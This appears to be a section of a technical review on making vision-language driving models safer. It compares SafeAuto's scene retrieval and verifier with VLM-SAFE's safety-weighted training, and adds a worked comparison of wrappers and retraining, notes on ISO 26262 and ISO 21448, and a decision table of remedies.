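The loss accounts only loosely for the size of an error. With the chosen settings, a target digit of 2 gets a probability of about 0.85, and 1 and 3 get about 0.08 each. The weight falls by about 15% per position, so the last digit of a five-digit number counts about half as much as the first, although an error there may be ten thousand times smaller.

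On BDD-X, the new loss reduced the typical error in speed from 0.76 to 0.63 m/s. On DriveLM, the average error in the planned path barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.85 m. The share of manoeuvres that broke a rule fell from 11.64% to 8.44% on BDD-X but rose from 1.03% to 1.46% on DriveLM, an increase of about three decisions. The speed and path errors measure how far the model's output is from what the recorded driver did, so a smaller error makes a car safer only if that driver was safe and the model matches the driver at the moments that matter for safety.

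#### Looking up similar scenes

For each scene, SafeAuto combines the video, the car's recent motion and the verifier's predicates into a list of numbers. It then adds the most similar scene from its training data to the driving model's prompt, or the two most similar for the BDD-X dataset. SafeAuto trains this search to treat two scenes as similar when people described them in similar words.

Scene retrieval was the most effective part of SafeAuto. It raised the accuracy of the chosen manoeuvre from 61.94% to 91.00% on BDD-X and from 63.21% to 74.01% on DriveLM. On BDD-X, retrieval helped only when the search included the predicates. With only video and recent motion, accuracy was 59.91%, slightly worse than without any retrieved scenes. Eight of the 20 predicates describe the car's recent motion, so knowledge of traffic lights and signs may account for only part of the gain.

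The search and the verifier use the same predicates, so they share a weakness. If the detector misses a red light, the search may return scenes with clear roads, and the verifier will not flag the mistake. Giving the verifier its own detector would make the combination more useful.

Retrieval and the verifier also overlap in what they correct. On DriveLM, the verifier improved accuracy by 3.65 percentage points without retrieval but by only 0.59 with it, or about 25 decisions compared with four. A builder who tested the verifier without retrieval would therefore have expected about six times the benefit it gave in the full system. On BDD-X, the verifier added about one point with or without retrieval.

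### VLM-SAFE: safety scores during training

A vision-language model can also help train a driving system without running in the car. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to score recorded simulator scenes for reinforcement learning. The driving system is a small network rather than a vision-language model, so it isn't a driving model in the sense used here, but the method could apply to one.

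The training has three steps:

1. A vision-language model gives each front-camera image and speed a safety score α from 0 to 1. An empty road gets 1.0, a red light 0.3, and a pedestrian in the lane 0.2. If the simulator also flags a high risk, the software caps the score.
2. A world model learns to predict what will happen next, including the reward, the risk and the safety score.
3. The driving network practises on these predicted futures, without driving in the simulator.

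The score affects how strongly the network learns from rewards such as making progress. Each example has the weight

w = (ε + (1 − ε)α) exp(βA),

where A is how much better the action was than average for that situation, β controls the effect of A, and ε is a small constant that keeps the weight above zero. If ε is 0.1, an example with α = 0.9 has a factor of 0.91 in front of the exponential, while one with α = 0.2 has 0.28. In the dangerous scene, the network therefore learns from the reward less than a third as strongly.

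The score is the same for every action in a scene, so it doesn't favour braking over accelerating. A separate cost distinguishes between actions, based on collisions, time to collision, nearby objects and lane departure. The vision-language model only determines when training gives less weight to reward.

Qu and colleagues compared VLM-SAFE with four other methods on six groups of driving tasks in CARLA. VLM-SAFE earned the highest average reward in five groups and had the lowest cost in three. FOSP, the most similar in design, also combines a world model with a cost limit but doesn't use scores from a vision-language model. VLM-SAFE earned an average reward of 109.94 at roundabouts, compared with 70.83 for FOSP, but the two were practically equal on left turns, at 231.94 and 231.09. VLM-SAFE's results varied widely in four-lane traffic, where its average reward of 271.65 had a standard deviation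 of 139.81. It didn't have the best arrival rate in every group.

The results are encouraging but provide little evidence about performance on real roads, because the driving network received an overhead view with the intentions of surrounding vehicles drawn in, which no car's camera provides.

The method suits cases where the car has no time to query a large model. As with LSRE, mistakes in the labels can pass into the finished system. If a builder then uses the same vision-language model as a monitor, it may miss the same hazards it mislabelled during training.

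### When a combination is worth building

Suppose a driving model fails on 200 of 1,000 hazards. A wrapper would catch 90% of those failures and miss 20, while further training would fix 150 of the 200. Using both would leave between 0 and 20 failures, depending on how many of the 20 that the wrapper misses training fixes.

| Choice | Failures by the model | Wrapper catches | Accidents left |
|---|---|---|---|
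| Wrapper only | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Training only | 50 | – | 50 |
| Both, with unrelated failures | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Both, if training fixes only cases the wrapper already caught | 50 | 30 | 20 |

In the last row, training prevents no additional accidents, but it cuts interventions from 180 to 30, which makes for a smoother ride and fewer risky stops. A builder may reasonably want that, though it is a different benefit from greater safety.

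Further training and a wrapper can easily end up addressing the same failures. Training scenes often show clear, well-lit objects, which a wrapper's detector also handles well. To prevent more accidents, the builder should collect the failures that the wrapper missed and train on similar cases. The wrapper should use sensors or methods that played no part in the training.

Training also barely lowers the catch rate that the wrapper must reach. Under the earlier limit of one collision in 100 encounters, ReCogDrive's fine-tuning would lower the required rate only from 99.0% to about 98.3%.

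Developers have to test the wrapper again after training, since the remaining failures may be the difficult ones. Training can also change how the model normally drives. A limit that rarely affects an overly cautious model can cut short a better model's swerves, as fixed steering limits apparently did with LMDrive.

### What the safety standards ask

Two international standards for road vehicles cover different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as when a wrapper's processor crashes or a memory error makes the wrapper brake on a motorway. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a fault because the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a driving model runs exactly as designed but fails to brake for a pedestrian.

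A car needs analysis under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but neither standard settles whether a wrapper or further training is the better remedy. ISO 26262 allows developers to divide a safety requirement between redundant parts if the parts are sufficiently independent. A shared camera, detector or power supply weakens the case for independence. Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the resulting risk, and test for conditions they hadn't thought of. ReactBench-AD's edited scenes are useful for the known conditions, while long drives in the intended operating area help to find unknown ones.

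### A decision table

The choices below are starting points. "Short" means there is no time to query the driving model again, which is often the case below 2 or 3 s.

| Error | Access to weights | Time available | How often the requirement changes | Starting choice | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises a hazard but brakes too weakly | Yes | Short | Rarely | Train the braking, and keep a distance check that can brake | Safe plans on new hazards, collisions in closed loop, and the wrapper's catch rate on the failures that remain |
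| The same error | No | Short | Rarely | Distance check with its own detector and a fallback controller | Catch rate on unsafe plans, slowest response, and false alarms per hour |
| The model misses a hazard | Either | Short | Rarely | Distance check with a different type of sensor; add training if the hazard is visible to the model's cameras | Tests in which the cameras are blocked or the object is hard to see |
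| The model breaks a traffic rule | Either | Short or longer | Often, or by region | Rule-based wrapper; ask again only if time allows | Violations for each rule, with local exceptions, and false alarms on ordinary drives |
| The model turns the wrong way | Either | Longer, before the junction | With each route | Compare the waypoints with the route instruction | Alarms on wrong and correct turns, and a safe handover at the junction |
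| The model misunderstands an unusual scene | Yes | Short | Rarely | Train with labels from a larger model, and keep the distance check | Tests on kinds of scene absent from training, with labels checked by people |
| The same error | No | Longer | As new cases appear | Second vision-language model as a monitor | Catch rate on the driving model's own failures, and false alarms per hour |
| The model can't merge or overtake | Yes | Either | Rarely | Train the skill; use the wrapper only for collisions | Complete routes in unfamiliar places, with blocked routes counted separately |
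| The same error | No | Either | Rarely | Choose another driving model, or avoid roads that require the skill | Complete routes with the replacement model, or on the restricted roads |
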